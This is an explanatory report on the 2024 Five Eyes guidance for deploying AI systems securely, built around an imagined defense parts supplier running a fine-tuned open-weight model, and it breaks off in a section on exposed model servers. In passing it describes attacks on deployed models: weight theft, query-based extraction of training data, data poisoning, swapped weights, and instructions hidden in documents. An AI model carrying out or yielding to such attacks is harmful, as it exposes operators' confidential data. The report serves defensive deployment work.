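# The 2024 Five Eyes guidance on deploying AI systems securely

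## What the guidance is and whom it addresses

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* is an eleven-page set of voluntary security recommendations for organizations that run artificial intelligence (AI) systems they did not build. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published it on 15 April 2024 with six partner agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The guidance is mainly for organizations that install a finished AI model on machines they control and need to keep intruders from copying it, altering it or using it without permission.

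Seven agencies wrote the guidance. The three American ones are the FBI, the NSA (through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies protect their networks. The other four are the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

In its press release, the NSA (2024) first named two groups of readers: owners of national security systems, which are government computers that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence work, and companies in the "Defense Industrial Base", which supply the armed forces. It then extended the advice to "anyone bringing AI capabilities into a managed environment", meaning computers and networks that an IT department administers, especially where the threat and the value at stake are both high. CISA's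 alert of the same day, *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely*, left out the military framing and encouraged every organization that deploys externally developed AI to apply the relevant measures.

The order in which the guidance lists its readers explains much of its content. Some measures, such as shielding hardware against attackers who read its electromagnetic emissions, make sense for a weapons laboratory but very little for a regional hospital. The agencies concede that not every measure will suit every organization and tell deployers (the organizations that run the AI system) to adapt the list to their own uses and likely attackers. They give only modest help in choosing measures, ending with an unranked list of eight that they call "particularly important."

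### The center behind it and the promised series

The guidance was the first publication of the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center. Army General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's outgoing director, announced the center in September 2023, according to AP's *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). He placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with private industry and foreign partners to protect defense contractors against adversaries, chiefly China and Russia.

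More was to follow. In the 2024 press release the NSA listed the topics on which it planned further guidance with its partners:

- data security
- content authenticity
- model security
- identity management
- model testing and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses)
- incident response
- recovery

NSA has since published documents on at least two of these topics. *Content Credentials* (2025), written with the Australian, Canadian and British agencies, covers metadata that records where a picture or recording came from. *AI Data Security* (2025) explicitly builds on the 2024 guidance and covers the data that organizations use to train and operate AI systems. All the original partners except the Canadian centre joined in the second document.

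Two 2026 publications cover subjects missing from the 2024 list. In April, the NSA (2026) joined an Australian-led document on AI agents, which are systems that use tools and take actions with limited human involvement. The 2024 guidance makes little provision for them. In May, the NSA (2026) published advice on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data.

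The May release came from the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center, which the agency now calls the Super Intelligence Security Center. The name probably changed because of an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which President Trump directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, including websites (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*). The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the new term means the same as "artificial intelligence" in its existing legal definition. Agencies do not have to revise historical documents, so the 2024 guidance can keep its title.

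### What falls inside the scope

The guidance covers machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from data, but not older kinds of AI that follow hand-written rules. It addresses organizations that run a system designed and developed by another organization, either on their own premises or in a private cloud, which is cloud infrastructure reserved for a single organization. The agencies call their practices "most applicable" to these deployers and say they do not apply to organizations that only use AI deployed by others.

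Three cases show where the line runs.

The guidance fully covers a manufacturer that downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone take a copy, and runs it in its own server room. The manufacturer controls the building, the network, the machines and the model file, and nobody else will secure them.

The guidance also covers a government department that runs a purchased model in a private cloud, on infrastructure set aside for it. The cloud operator may then be responsible for the physical machines, and the department for the model and for who may use it. For cloud deployments, the agencies also refer readers to a separate NSA list of ten cloud security strategies.

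When an accounting firm subscribes to a chatbot that its staff use on the vendor's website, the vendor is the deployer, and the guidance does not cover the firm. The firm does not hold the model, cannot inspect the servers and could not carry out most of the guidance's measures.

The scope statement does not settle a common arrangement between the last two, in which a company rents ordinary machines from a public cloud provider and installs a downloaded model on them itself. This is not a private cloud, but the company does deploy the system, and "most applicable" is weaker wording than the exclusion. The sensible reading is therefore that the guidance applies to whatever the company controls, such as who can read the model file, but not to the locks on the data centre.

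### Two parent documents

The seven agencies did not start from a blank page. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA had led a much larger group, with agencies from 18 countries, in publishing the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*; the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) gives the date as 27 November. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the contributors. The Guidelines follow an AI system through its life in four parts:

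1. Secure design, which includes working out who might attack the system and choosing a suitable model.
2. Secure development, which includes checking suppliers and documenting data and models.
3. Secure deployment, which includes protecting the infrastructure and the model and preparing for incidents.
4. Secure operation and maintenance, which includes monitoring, updates and the sharing of lessons.

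The 2024 guidance expands the third and fourth parts of the earlier guidelines and addresses a different audience. The NCSC and its partners wrote the earlier guidelines mainly for "providers", organizations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and offer it or put it into service under their own name. Some of these providers only call a model that another company hosts. The 2024 guidance addresses organizations that acquire a system and deploy it.

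The Guidelines advise providers to compute a cryptographic hash of each model file as soon as training ends. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so a recipient can check whether the file arrived intact. The 2024 guidance expands this measure into a storage routine for deployers. It advises them to hash and encrypt a copy of every release of the model, archive the copies in a tamper-proof location, and keep the hashes or the encryption keys in a separate secure vault, so that an intruder who reaches the archive does not also find the keys there.

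The description "two parts out of four" is not quite accurate, however, because the 2024 guidance also gives deployers duties from the other two. In the Guidelines, the advice to treat an imported model as untrusted code and isolate it comes under secure design, and the advice on suppliers comes under secure development. This overlap was probably unavoidable, since a deployer who receives a finished model has no design phase in which to catch a bad one and has to check it on arrival.

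The second document that the 2024 guidance builds on is *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, which Australia's cyber security centre released with international partners in January 2024. In *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024), the Australian Signals Directorate describes it as advice for medium and large organizations on using AI securely, which makes it a better starting point for an accounting firm that subscribes to a chatbot. It seems to have contributed little to the 2024 guidance. The agencies cite it for two measures, phishing-resistant login methods and backups that nobody can alter, compared with seven for the Guidelines.

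### How the recommendations are arranged

The recommendations fall into three parts with fifteen headings between them.

| Part of the guidance | Headings |
|---|---|
| Secure the deployment environment | Governance; architecture; hardened configurations; protection of networks |
| Continuously protect the AI system | Validation before and during use; exposed APIs; monitoring of model behaviour; protection of model weights |
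| Secure AI operation and maintenance | Access controls; user training; audits and penetration testing; logging and monitoring; updates and patches; high availability and disaster recovery; secure deletion |

Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Launches Guidance for Secure AI Deployment* presents the guidance's three parts as the three main steps of a deployment. They are only roughly in chronological order. The first part covers the environment the model will go into, and the last covers routine work in later years, but the parts overlap too much to serve as a timetable. Monitoring appears in all three, access control appears in the first and third, and the middle part includes work to do before launch and every day after it. Much of the guidance is ordinary IT security applied to AI systems, and many of the measures carry a code that refers to the Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a voluntary US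 baseline of security practices for organizations of every kind.

### One request through a deployed system

Following one question through such a system helps show what the measures protect. For example, an engineer might open a page on the company's internal network and ask a language model which coating suits a part that will sit in salt water.

The page sends the question over an encrypted connection to the system's application programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs send requests to the model. Here the system should check who is asking and whether they are allowed to. The application then usually adds standing instructions from the operator, and sometimes relevant passages from company documents, none of which the engineer sees.

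The combined text goes to the inference server, the software that loads the model and answers requests. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into numbers. It then calculates with those numbers and the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what the model does. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized portable drive but is too much for most single graphics processors, so the server spreads the weights over the memory of several.

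The calculation yields a score for every token that could come next. The server converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces an end marker. The answer returns through the API, perhaps passing through a filter for material the engineer should not receive, and the system logs the exchange.

The model's weights stay the same from one request to the next unless somebody retrains or replaces the model, but the log keeps the engineer's question, the answer and any company documents sent with the question. The agencies therefore list logs and outputs, along with the weights, as sensitive information that a deployer should encrypt.

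### What the agencies expect attackers to do

The NSA and its partners expect attacks mainly from actors who already steal secrets and intellectual property for advantage, and who "may seek to co-opt deployed AI systems and apply them to malicious ends". These attackers can use techniques specific to AI, techniques that work on any computer, or both. The agencies consider a combination more effective against layered defenses. The dangers are theft, tampering and misuse, and each can occur at some point along the path of the engineer's question.

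In the Guidelines, the NCSC and its partners distinguish between direct and indirect theft. In direct theft, an intruder copies the file of weights and can then run the model anywhere, out of the owner's sight. In indirect theft, an attacker sends many questions through the API and uses the answers to reconstruct what the model does or to recover some of its training data. Securing the file does not prevent indirect theft, because the attacker never needs access to it.

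Tampering means changing what the system does while it appears to work normally. An attacker might plant false or malicious examples in the training data (data poisoning), swap the weights for an altered version, or edit the inference server's settings. Misuse requires no change to the model. An attacker can use a stolen password or a cleverly worded prompt to make the system serve their purposes instead of the operator's.

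The agencies give little evidence in the guidance. They describe no attack on a deployed AI system, give no figures for how often the dangers they list occur, and do not say which one a deployer should worry about first. There may have been few cases on the public record in April 2024, or the agencies may know of cases they cannot publish. A reader outside government cannot tell which explanation is right.

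### A defense supplier as the running example

This report illustrates the measures with one imaginary deployer, a company that makes parts for military aircraft. The company wants its engineers to have an AI assistant that can answer questions about its products. It can't use a subscription chatbot because it does not want its drawings and test reports on anyone else's servers. Instead, it downloads an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters (another word for the weights) and installs it on servers in its own building. It then fine-tunes the model, which means briefly continuing its training on the company's confidential documents until it answers in the company's terms and about the company's parts. The engineers use the assistant through an internal page, and it can only answer questions and draft text.

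The supplier belongs to the Defense Industrial Base and runs an externally developed system on its own premises, so it is one of the guidance's main intended readers. By fine-tuning the model, the supplier does some of the developer's work, but the guidance still applies to it because the agencies expect deployers to fine-tune and tell them to protect the proprietary data they use for it. The supplier may also count as a provider under the 2023 Guidelines, since it puts a system it partly developed into service under its own name.

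Fine-tuning also makes a model's weights more worth stealing. The agencies want weights guarded closely because they embody expensive computing power, refined algorithms and training data that may be sensitive. That reason hardly applies to the model the supplier originally downloaded, since a thief could download the same file free from the same website. But the fine-tuned version exists only in the supplier's building, and its weights have absorbed something of the confidential documents. Anyone who copies those weights can question the model about military aircraft parts for as long as they like.

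## Who answers for the system and what the developer must supply

The NSA and its partners begin by recommending that an organization deploying an AI system decide early who is accountable for it, which risks to accept, where the system's boundary lies, and what the developer must provide. Without these decisions, nobody may notice that technical security measures are missing, though the decisions themselves don't keep intruders out.

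### One accountable person

The agencies advise that whoever is responsible for the organization's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the security of the AI system. Many AI projects start without that person's involvement. At the defense supplier, the engineering department could easily buy the graphics processors, download the model and have the assistant running before the security chief hears of it. The engineers would then look after the quality of the answers, leaving nobody responsible for passwords and patches. When a department outside IT runs the system, the agencies tell that department to work with IT and confirm that the environment meets the organization's usual standards.

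A weakness of this arrangement is that the security chief of a mid-sized manufacturer probably knows far more about firewalls than about fine-tuning, and may approve a system they cannot judge. The agencies recommend a "collaborative culture" in which data scientists, infrastructure staff and security staff can all raise concerns, which is sensible but hard to check. Their request for documented roles is more practical. The supplier's list could be short: the security chief answers for the whole system, a named engineer explains the model to the chief, an administrator runs the server, and the managers who own the confidential documents decide which of them go into fine-tuning.

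### Accepted risks and the boundary

The agencies also ask deployers to document threats, their possible impact and "risk acceptance", a decision to tolerate a danger instead of removing it. For example, an authorized engineer could ask the assistant about a part and copy the answer onto paper. The supplier can't prevent this without taking the assistant away from its engineers, so it will probably accept the risk. A useful record would include the reason, the likely damage, a review date and the name of the person who decided. The agencies do not say how senior that person should be, but it should not be the project leader, who wants to launch.

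Deployers should then identify the security boundaries of their IT environment and work out how the AI system fits within them. For most software, this means drawing a line around some machines and listing the connections that cross it, but fine-tuning makes this harder. Suppose the supplier keeps the documents of two aircraft programs in separate folders, and each engineer may open only one. If the supplier fine-tunes a single model on both folders, the folder permissions no longer keep the programs apart, because the model stores what it learned from both in the same weights and may answer any engineer's questions about either aircraft. The supplier has to train a model for each program or restrict the assistant to people who may see both sets of documents, and either option takes much less work before training than after.

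### What a threat model contains

The agencies tell deployers to require a threat model from the system's "primary developer" and to use it as a guide when they choose security measures and look for blind spots. A threat model is a written account of what an organization needs to protect in a system, who might attack it, how they could get in and what defenses are in place. It usually starts with a description of how data moves through the system and ends with the risks that remain.

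The developer and the deployer each know things the other does not. The developer knows where the training data came from, which attacks it tried on the model, and what it assumed about where the model would run, for instance that only trusted staff would have access to the server. The deployer knows its own building, staff and likely attackers. If the deployer later gives subcontractors access, the developer's tests no longer match the real use, and someone will notice only if the developer wrote the assumption down.

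A short threat model for the supplier's assistant might look like this:

| Asset | Attacker | Route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights | Foreign intelligence service | Takes over an administrator's account and copies the file | Two people must approve access to the weights; alerts on large transfers |
| Confidential documents used in fine-tuning | Spy with an engineer's password | Asks the assistant many questions that draw out what it learned | Phishing-resistant login; alerts on unusual questioning |
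| Correct answers about parts | Saboteur | Plants an altered model on a download site, or false reports among the fine-tuning documents | Check the file's hash and origin; keep a catalog of approved documents |
| The inference server | Criminal gang | Exploits a known flaw in unpatched software and demands a ransom | Prompt patching; backups that nobody can alter |
| Logs of questions and answers | Disgruntled administrator | Reads or copies the logs | Encryption; separate accounts for administration; a record of who opened the logs |

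Three of the five attack routes would work against almost any company computer. The other two, extracting secrets through questions and planting an altered model or false training documents, are specific to machine learning. A full version would also estimate how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. The supplier would probably rank the weights and documents first, because it can rebuild a server but can't recall a stolen copy of either.

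### What to ask for in a contract

The agencies give only brief advice on contracts and no sample clauses. They advise deployers to "consider" the security requirements of the deployment environment when drawing up contracts for AI products or services, and to consider contract terms for data they acquire from third parties.

Recent US government purchasing documents are more useful as templates. In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a clause for certain purchases of large language models. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the clause covers notices of model changes and security incidents, disclosure of modifications by foreign governments, and the return and deletion of data. Contractors must also pass some of these duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. A Pentagon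 instruction on software development, in force since 8 September, also requires providers of approved AI services to guarantee that they will not use government data or prompts to train outside models, and to let designated authorities audit how people use the service, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

A private deployer could copy most of this. It could also ask explicitly for the threat model, since a developer has little reason to provide one after the sale. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes standard contract language, issued by the Pentagon in October 2026, that lets its buyers obtain model documentation and, in some cases, details of training and safeguards. The language is meant to help check models for truthfulness and ideological neutrality, but a buyer could use similar wording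 to obtain security documents.

### When the developer offers no contract and no threat model

A deployer can "require" a threat model from a developer that wants its business. The supplier, however, downloaded its model for free, and its only agreement with the developer is a license. Such licenses usually disclaim every warranty, and the developer might not reply if the supplier asked for a threat model.

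Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies allow for this case by asking deployers to make sure that the risks "are understood and accepted" where part of the supply chain cannot meet the organization's standards. To understand those risks, the supplier can gather whatever the developer has published about the model and write the missing threat model itself. The agencies cite public catalogs of attack techniques from MITRE, a non-profit research organization, and OWASP, a software security foundation. A newer draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), classifies attacks on AI systems by stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It concentrates on AI agents, so the supplier would need only part of it.

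The supplier could instead pay an intermediary that packages and supports open-weight models. That would give it a support contact and perhaps a promise of updates, but the intermediary did not train the model either and cannot vouch for the training data. A company that sells the government a service built on somebody else's model is in a similar position under the GSA clause. Legal 500 points out that such a company may have to meet the requirements even if it does not control the model.

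A contract can require a vendor to tell its customers about break-ins and newly found flaws. That warning is much of what the supplier loses when it uses a free model without a contract, because the publisher owes it nothing. The supplier should therefore assign a named person to follow the developer's release notes and public lists of software vulnerabilities. It should also treat the model as untrusted until the model has been inspected and tested. If the remaining risk is too high, the supplier should choose a model from a developer that will sign a contract.

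One advantage of downloaded weights is that the developer can't switch off or alter a copy that sits in the supplier's building, so the supplier has this protection without a contract clause. In June 2026 President Trump told national security agencies to use such clauses to make sure no company can disable or materially modify the AI they depend on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

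### How voluntary advice becomes binding

The 2024 guidance is voluntary, although advice of this kind can become an obligation. The agencies offer it "as is" and without warranty, and set no penalty for ignoring it.

The simplest way to make the guidance binding is a private contract. If an aircraft manufacturer requires its suppliers by contract to follow the guidance, a supplier that doesn't is in breach. Governments do the same through procurement rules, which put a standard clause into thousands of contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* gives the example of NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that contractors must now implement under federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services. NIST is preparing versions of those controls for AI systems, so AI security advice could enter contracts the same way.

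Failing to comply with these clauses can have legal consequences. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* recounts settlements that the Justice Department reached throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to comply. A court or regulator can also treat a voluntary document as evidence of what a careful organization would have done. The law firm Crowell & Moring, writing on Mondaq, expects that NIST's draft advice on AI security could be used this way. The 2024 guidance could be too, although that is only an inference.

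The supplier already has binding duties of this sort. Some of its drawings are probably "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret government information. Defense contractors must protect it under another NIST standard, SP 800-171. A server that stores such drawings, or stores logs that quote them, would fall under those rules whether or not it runs AI. It is less clear whether weights fine-tuned on the drawings count as controlled information, so the cautious course is to protect them as if they did. The duties may also grow, because a rule that the government proposed in June 2026 would require contractors for all agencies to follow the standard's newer third revision, according to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026).

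### Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act

In section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, Congress ordered the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), lists many of the same subjects as the 2024 guidance, including insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The Secretary must then amend the defense procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

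The duties would fall on companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department under a contract. Congress wants the requirements matched to the task, so a company that only hosts a model would not have all the duties of one that trains it. The strictest level should give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the security benefits against how much the requirements would slow AI development. The section refers to NIST's publications and to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's program for checking contractors' security, but does not mention the 2024 guidance.

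The supplier in the running example would probably fall outside section 1513. Congress limited the section to AI systems that the department acquires, and the supplier built its assistant for its own engineers. If the supplier later sold the assistant to the Air Force, the section would apply. The GSA clause has a similar gap, since it excludes certain internal systems that the government neither receives nor uses. An internal assistant that has taken in military drawings could therefore fall outside both measures.

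Progress has been slow. Congress set a deadline for a status report on the framework but not for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) gives the report's deadline as 16 June 2026. After that date, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* noted that the deadline had passed and that the framework's content was still unsettled. By autumn 2026, no framework or contract clause seems to have been published.

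In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, the program that Congress wanted to build on, after small and medium-sized firms complained about the cost. That phase would have required outside assessors to confirm that contractors comply. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that a task force is reviewing the whole program and that contractors meanwhile mostly assess themselves against SP 800-171. A quick result was unlikely even without the suspension. Crowell & Moring trace CMMC to a provision in the 2020 defense act, and the department finalized the program only in autumn 2025.

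Section 6601 of the same act also directs the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In September 2026, two senators introduced S. 5601, a bill that would require the largest AI contractors to report on how they protect model weights and to warn the Pentagon of acute national security risks within 72 hours. It would cover companies that have or seek at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and that also either spend heavily on AI research or use a model from a company that does, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The bill is not law, and a parts manufacturer would almost certainly fall below the threshold.

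### The codes in the guidance

The guidance contains fifteen different codes such as "CPG 1.B", which refers to section 1, goal B of a baseline called the Cybersecurity Performance Goals. The codes help a deployer with limited time because they mark measures that build on what the organization should already do for its other computers. The demand for a developer's threat model and the advice to filter prompts have no codes.

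The codes refer to an edition that CISA has since replaced. It announced the new one in *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), adding a section on governance. HSToday's *CISA Unveils Enhanced Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* reports that CISA also regrouped existing goals and removed some that were redundant, unclear or little used. An old code may therefore no longer lead to the same goal. Neither the announcement nor HSToday's summary includes a conversion table, so deployers should look for the subject of a goal instead of its number. Three codes show what changed:

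- **1.B, organizational cybersecurity leadership.** The agencies attach this code to the advice on a single accountable person. Leadership and accountability now belong to the new "Govern" section, which also has two additional goals. The subject has gained weight.
- **2.F, network segmentation.** This means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. CISA has added a goal on using zero trust, a design in which the network verifies every request, to limit such movement, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The agencies had already recommended zero trust in 2024, without a code of its own.
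- **1.G, supply chain incident reporting.** The agencies cite it for contracts with data suppliers. Inside Privacy describes a new goal on outside providers with deep access to an organization's systems, such as companies that manage its IT. It would matter to the supplier if a contractor maintained the AI server.

CISA also now rates each goal for cost, impact and ease of implementation. The 2024 guidance has no such ratings, but a small deployer that can't do everything at once could use CISA's to decide which of the coded measures to do first.

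### Priorities in NIST's draft profile

In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes that organizations should aim for, to three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defense, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each outcome, it adds considerations specific to AI and proposes a priority.

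The advice on contracts shows the difference in approach. The agencies ask deployers to "consider" security requirements when drawing up a contract, which a deployer could claim to have done after a brief conversation. The matching outcome in NIST's framework is that an organization has set security requirements for its suppliers, ranked them and written them into its agreements, which an auditor can check by reading the contract. The profile also rates the urgency of this work against the other outcomes, whereas the 2024 guidance closes with an unranked list that does not mention contracts.

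The priorities are still provisional. In the draft, Megas and colleagues asked reviewers how AI-specific considerations should affect each outcome's ranking. The comment period closed on 30 January 2026, and no later draft seems to have appeared by autumn. A deployer can use the ranking as a starting point, but it is too early to write it into a contract.

### The reaction in 2024

Andrew Bolster, a research manager at Synopsys's software security business, thought the guidance contained little new security doctrine. Rowe's *Deploying AI systems* quoted him as seeing a trend of "doubling down on existing secure software development processes", which he approved of. He also thought the guidance was right to make data scientists and security staff share responsibility. His approval is weak evidence because his employer sold tools for those existing processes. He also credited the agencies with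 emphasizing the need to maintain software bills of materials, which list the components in a program. The guidance never mentions them, although it does ask for version control and catalogs of data sources.

There is still a good case for the approach. A thief who wants the supplier's weights will probably try a stolen password first, and the supplier already has people and tools to deal with stolen passwords. A separate security program for AI would need its own budget and staff, and attackers could exploit any gap between the two programs. Congress took a similar view in section 1513, where it asked the Pentagon to extend its existing frameworks and, as far as feasible, to design the extra requirements for all software.

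The approach works less well where a model differs from ordinary software. A programmer who finds a flaw in the inference server can correct the faulty lines and send out a patch, but there are no faulty lines to correct when a model follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. The developer can retrain the model to resist such instructions, though neither the developer nor the deployer can be sure that the next attack will fail.

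## Hardening the servers and network that run the model

An intruder who takes over an engineer's laptop is already inside the supplier's network. To limit the damage, the guidance relies on zero trust, which the NSA and its partners describe as a mindset that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". In older designs, a company defends the outer edge of its network, and a machine inside can usually connect to any other. Under zero trust, an engineer's question to the supplier's assistant goes through several checks, each of which should still work if an attacker gets past another.

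### From the laptop to the server

The supplier first divides its network into segments separated by firewalls. The inference server gets its own segment, away from the office computers and factory machines, so a criminal who takes over a laptop in the accounts department can't connect to the model.

The agencies recommend that firewalls work from allow lists. The supplier's list could be short:

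| From | To | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' laptops | Web page of the assistant | Asking questions |
| Web page's server | Inference server | Passing questions to the model |
| Administrator's workstation | Inference server | Maintenance |
| Inference server | Internal update store | Fetching checked updates |
| Inference server | Log server | Sending logs |

The firewall blocks everything else, including connections from the inference server to the internet. An intruder on that server would have to take over another machine before moving the 140 gigabytes of weights out of the building. The drawback is that the inference software can't download its own updates, so the administrator has to fetch them, check them and place them in the internal store.

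To protect data in transit, the agencies recommend the latest version of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web pages. When an engineer's laptop connects to a server, the server presents a certificate from an authority the laptop already trusts and proves that it holds the matching private key. The two machines then agree on temporary keys, encrypt what they send and reject any message altered on the way. An intruder on the office network can see that the laptop and the server are exchanging data, but can't read what the engineer asked.

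The supplier should also encrypt the connection between the web page's server and the inference server. This encryption is easy to leave out because the two machines may sit in the same rack, but the connection carries the same question plus any company documents the page has added. TLS does not protect this data from someone who controls either machine.

### Logging in

The engineer logs in to the page with multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires more than a password. Many companies use a six-digit code sent by text message. An attacker can defeat this kind of MFA with a fake login page. When the engineer types the password and code into the fake page, the attacker's software enters both on the real one within seconds.

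The agencies specify phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA). The usual form is a security key, a small device that plugs into a laptop and holds a separate private key for each site where its owner has registered it. At login, the browser sends the device the page's address, and the device signs only if that address matches a registered site. A fake page has a different address, so the attacker gets no usable signature even if the page fools the user.

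After an engineer logs in, the browser keeps a session token so that they don't have to log in again for every question. Malware on the laptop can steal this token. Short sessions limit the damage a stolen token can do.

### One request under two sets of rules

Once the system has identified the engineer, it has to determine what she may use. Suppose the supplier has trained a separate model for each of its two aircraft programs. Last week, the engineer moved from the first program to the second. She now asks the first program's model for an old test result, using a company laptop that has missed two months of security updates.

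Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. If an employee's role is still "product engineer" and product engineers may use the assistant, the system allows her request.

Attribute-based access control grants or refuses a request based on facts about the person, the resource and the device at that moment. The supplier's rule might require the user to be a product engineer, her current program to match the model's, and her laptop to have this month's updates. She meets only one of the three conditions, so the system refuses her request.

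The agencies prefer attribute-based rules to role-based ones "where feasible". An administrator could achieve some of the same control by creating a role for each program, but somebody would have to change an engineer's role the day she moved to another program, and the number of roles would grow with every new distinction. Attribute-based rules depend on accurate records, though. If the personnel database still listed the engineer under her old program and her laptop were up to date, the system would still let her in.

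### A separate route for administrators

Administrators can change the server's settings, read its logs and reach the weights. The guidance therefore distinguishes them from ordinary users and calls for them to use multifactor authentication and privileged access workstations, which are computers used only for administration. The agencies also want two-person control over the weights.

At the supplier, the administrator would read email on an ordinary laptop and maintain the inference server from a second laptop, with a separate account and no email or web browsing. If the administrator opened a malicious attachment, it would infect the first laptop, which the firewall blocks from reaching the server. The agencies' closing list of important measures begins with regularly checking privileged devices, like the second laptop, for signs of an intruder.

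### Containers, virtual machines and the shared GPU driver

The inference server has to process any text users send and load a large model file from the internet. A flaw in the server's code could let an attacker run commands on the machine. The agencies recommend sandboxing the server in a hardened container or virtual machine.

A container is a set of programs that the operating system confines to their own files, their own list of running programs and a limited share of memory. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware among the virtual machines. To escape a container, an attacker needs a flaw in the shared kernel or in the software that sets up containers. Escaping a virtual machine requires a flaw in the hypervisor,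 which usually exposes much less code to attack.

Hardening means removing whatever the server does not need. The supplier's container would run under an account without administrator rights, could read the weights but not change them, and would have no access to other folders on the machine.

Graphics processors (GPUs) weaken this isolation. Programs use a GPU through a driver, part of which runs inside the kernel with full rights over the machine. A container needs access to the host's driver to use the GPU. For NVIDIA's chips, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides that access, partly by running helper programs with high privileges on the host whenever a container starts. A flaw in the driver or the toolkit can therefore let an attacker escape the container.

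In 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how one of the toolkit's helpers accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use those settings to run the attacker's code and give the attacker full control of the host. The flaw, CVE-2025-23266, has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, though older versions were vulnerable only in one mode of operation.

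NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July 2025, about two months after Wiz reported the flaw through a hacking contest. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists toolkit version 1.17.8 as the fix. Operators who could not upgrade immediately could turn off the faulty helper in the toolkit's settings.

The danger depends on whose containers run on the machine. Wiz worried most about cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared hardware, because one customer could steal every other customer's data and models. An attacker must already be able to run code on the target, according to the Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). CISA's assessment of 18 July 2025, included in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), recorded no exploitation.

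The supplier has no other customers on its server, so its main risk is malicious code in a ready-made container downloaded from a public site. The login checks wouldn't help, because the administrator would be the one starting the container. Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, rather than relying on containers alone.

A virtual machine gives the most protection when it has whole GPUs to itself, because the driver then runs inside the virtual machine rather than on the host. If several virtual machines share one GPU, a program called the Virtual GPU Manager divides it between them, and they again depend on the same privileged code. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-24187)* lists that manager among the products affected by a memory error in NVIDIA's Linux driver. The supplier's model needs several GPUs anyway, so the company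 loses little by assigning them all to one virtual machine.

Bugs can also undo an isolation setting without any attacker. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the toolkit list a fix in version 1.18.2 for an error that gave a container every GPU on the machine when its operator had specified none. An administrator should therefore check after each update what the container can reach.

### Model servers open to the internet

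Much of the evidence that these ordinary controls matter comes from people who run models without them. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, which scans the internet for reachable machines. They looked for hosts running Ollama, a free program that lets people run open-weight models on their own hardware. Over 293 days they made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries, according to SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of the exposed hosts were in China.

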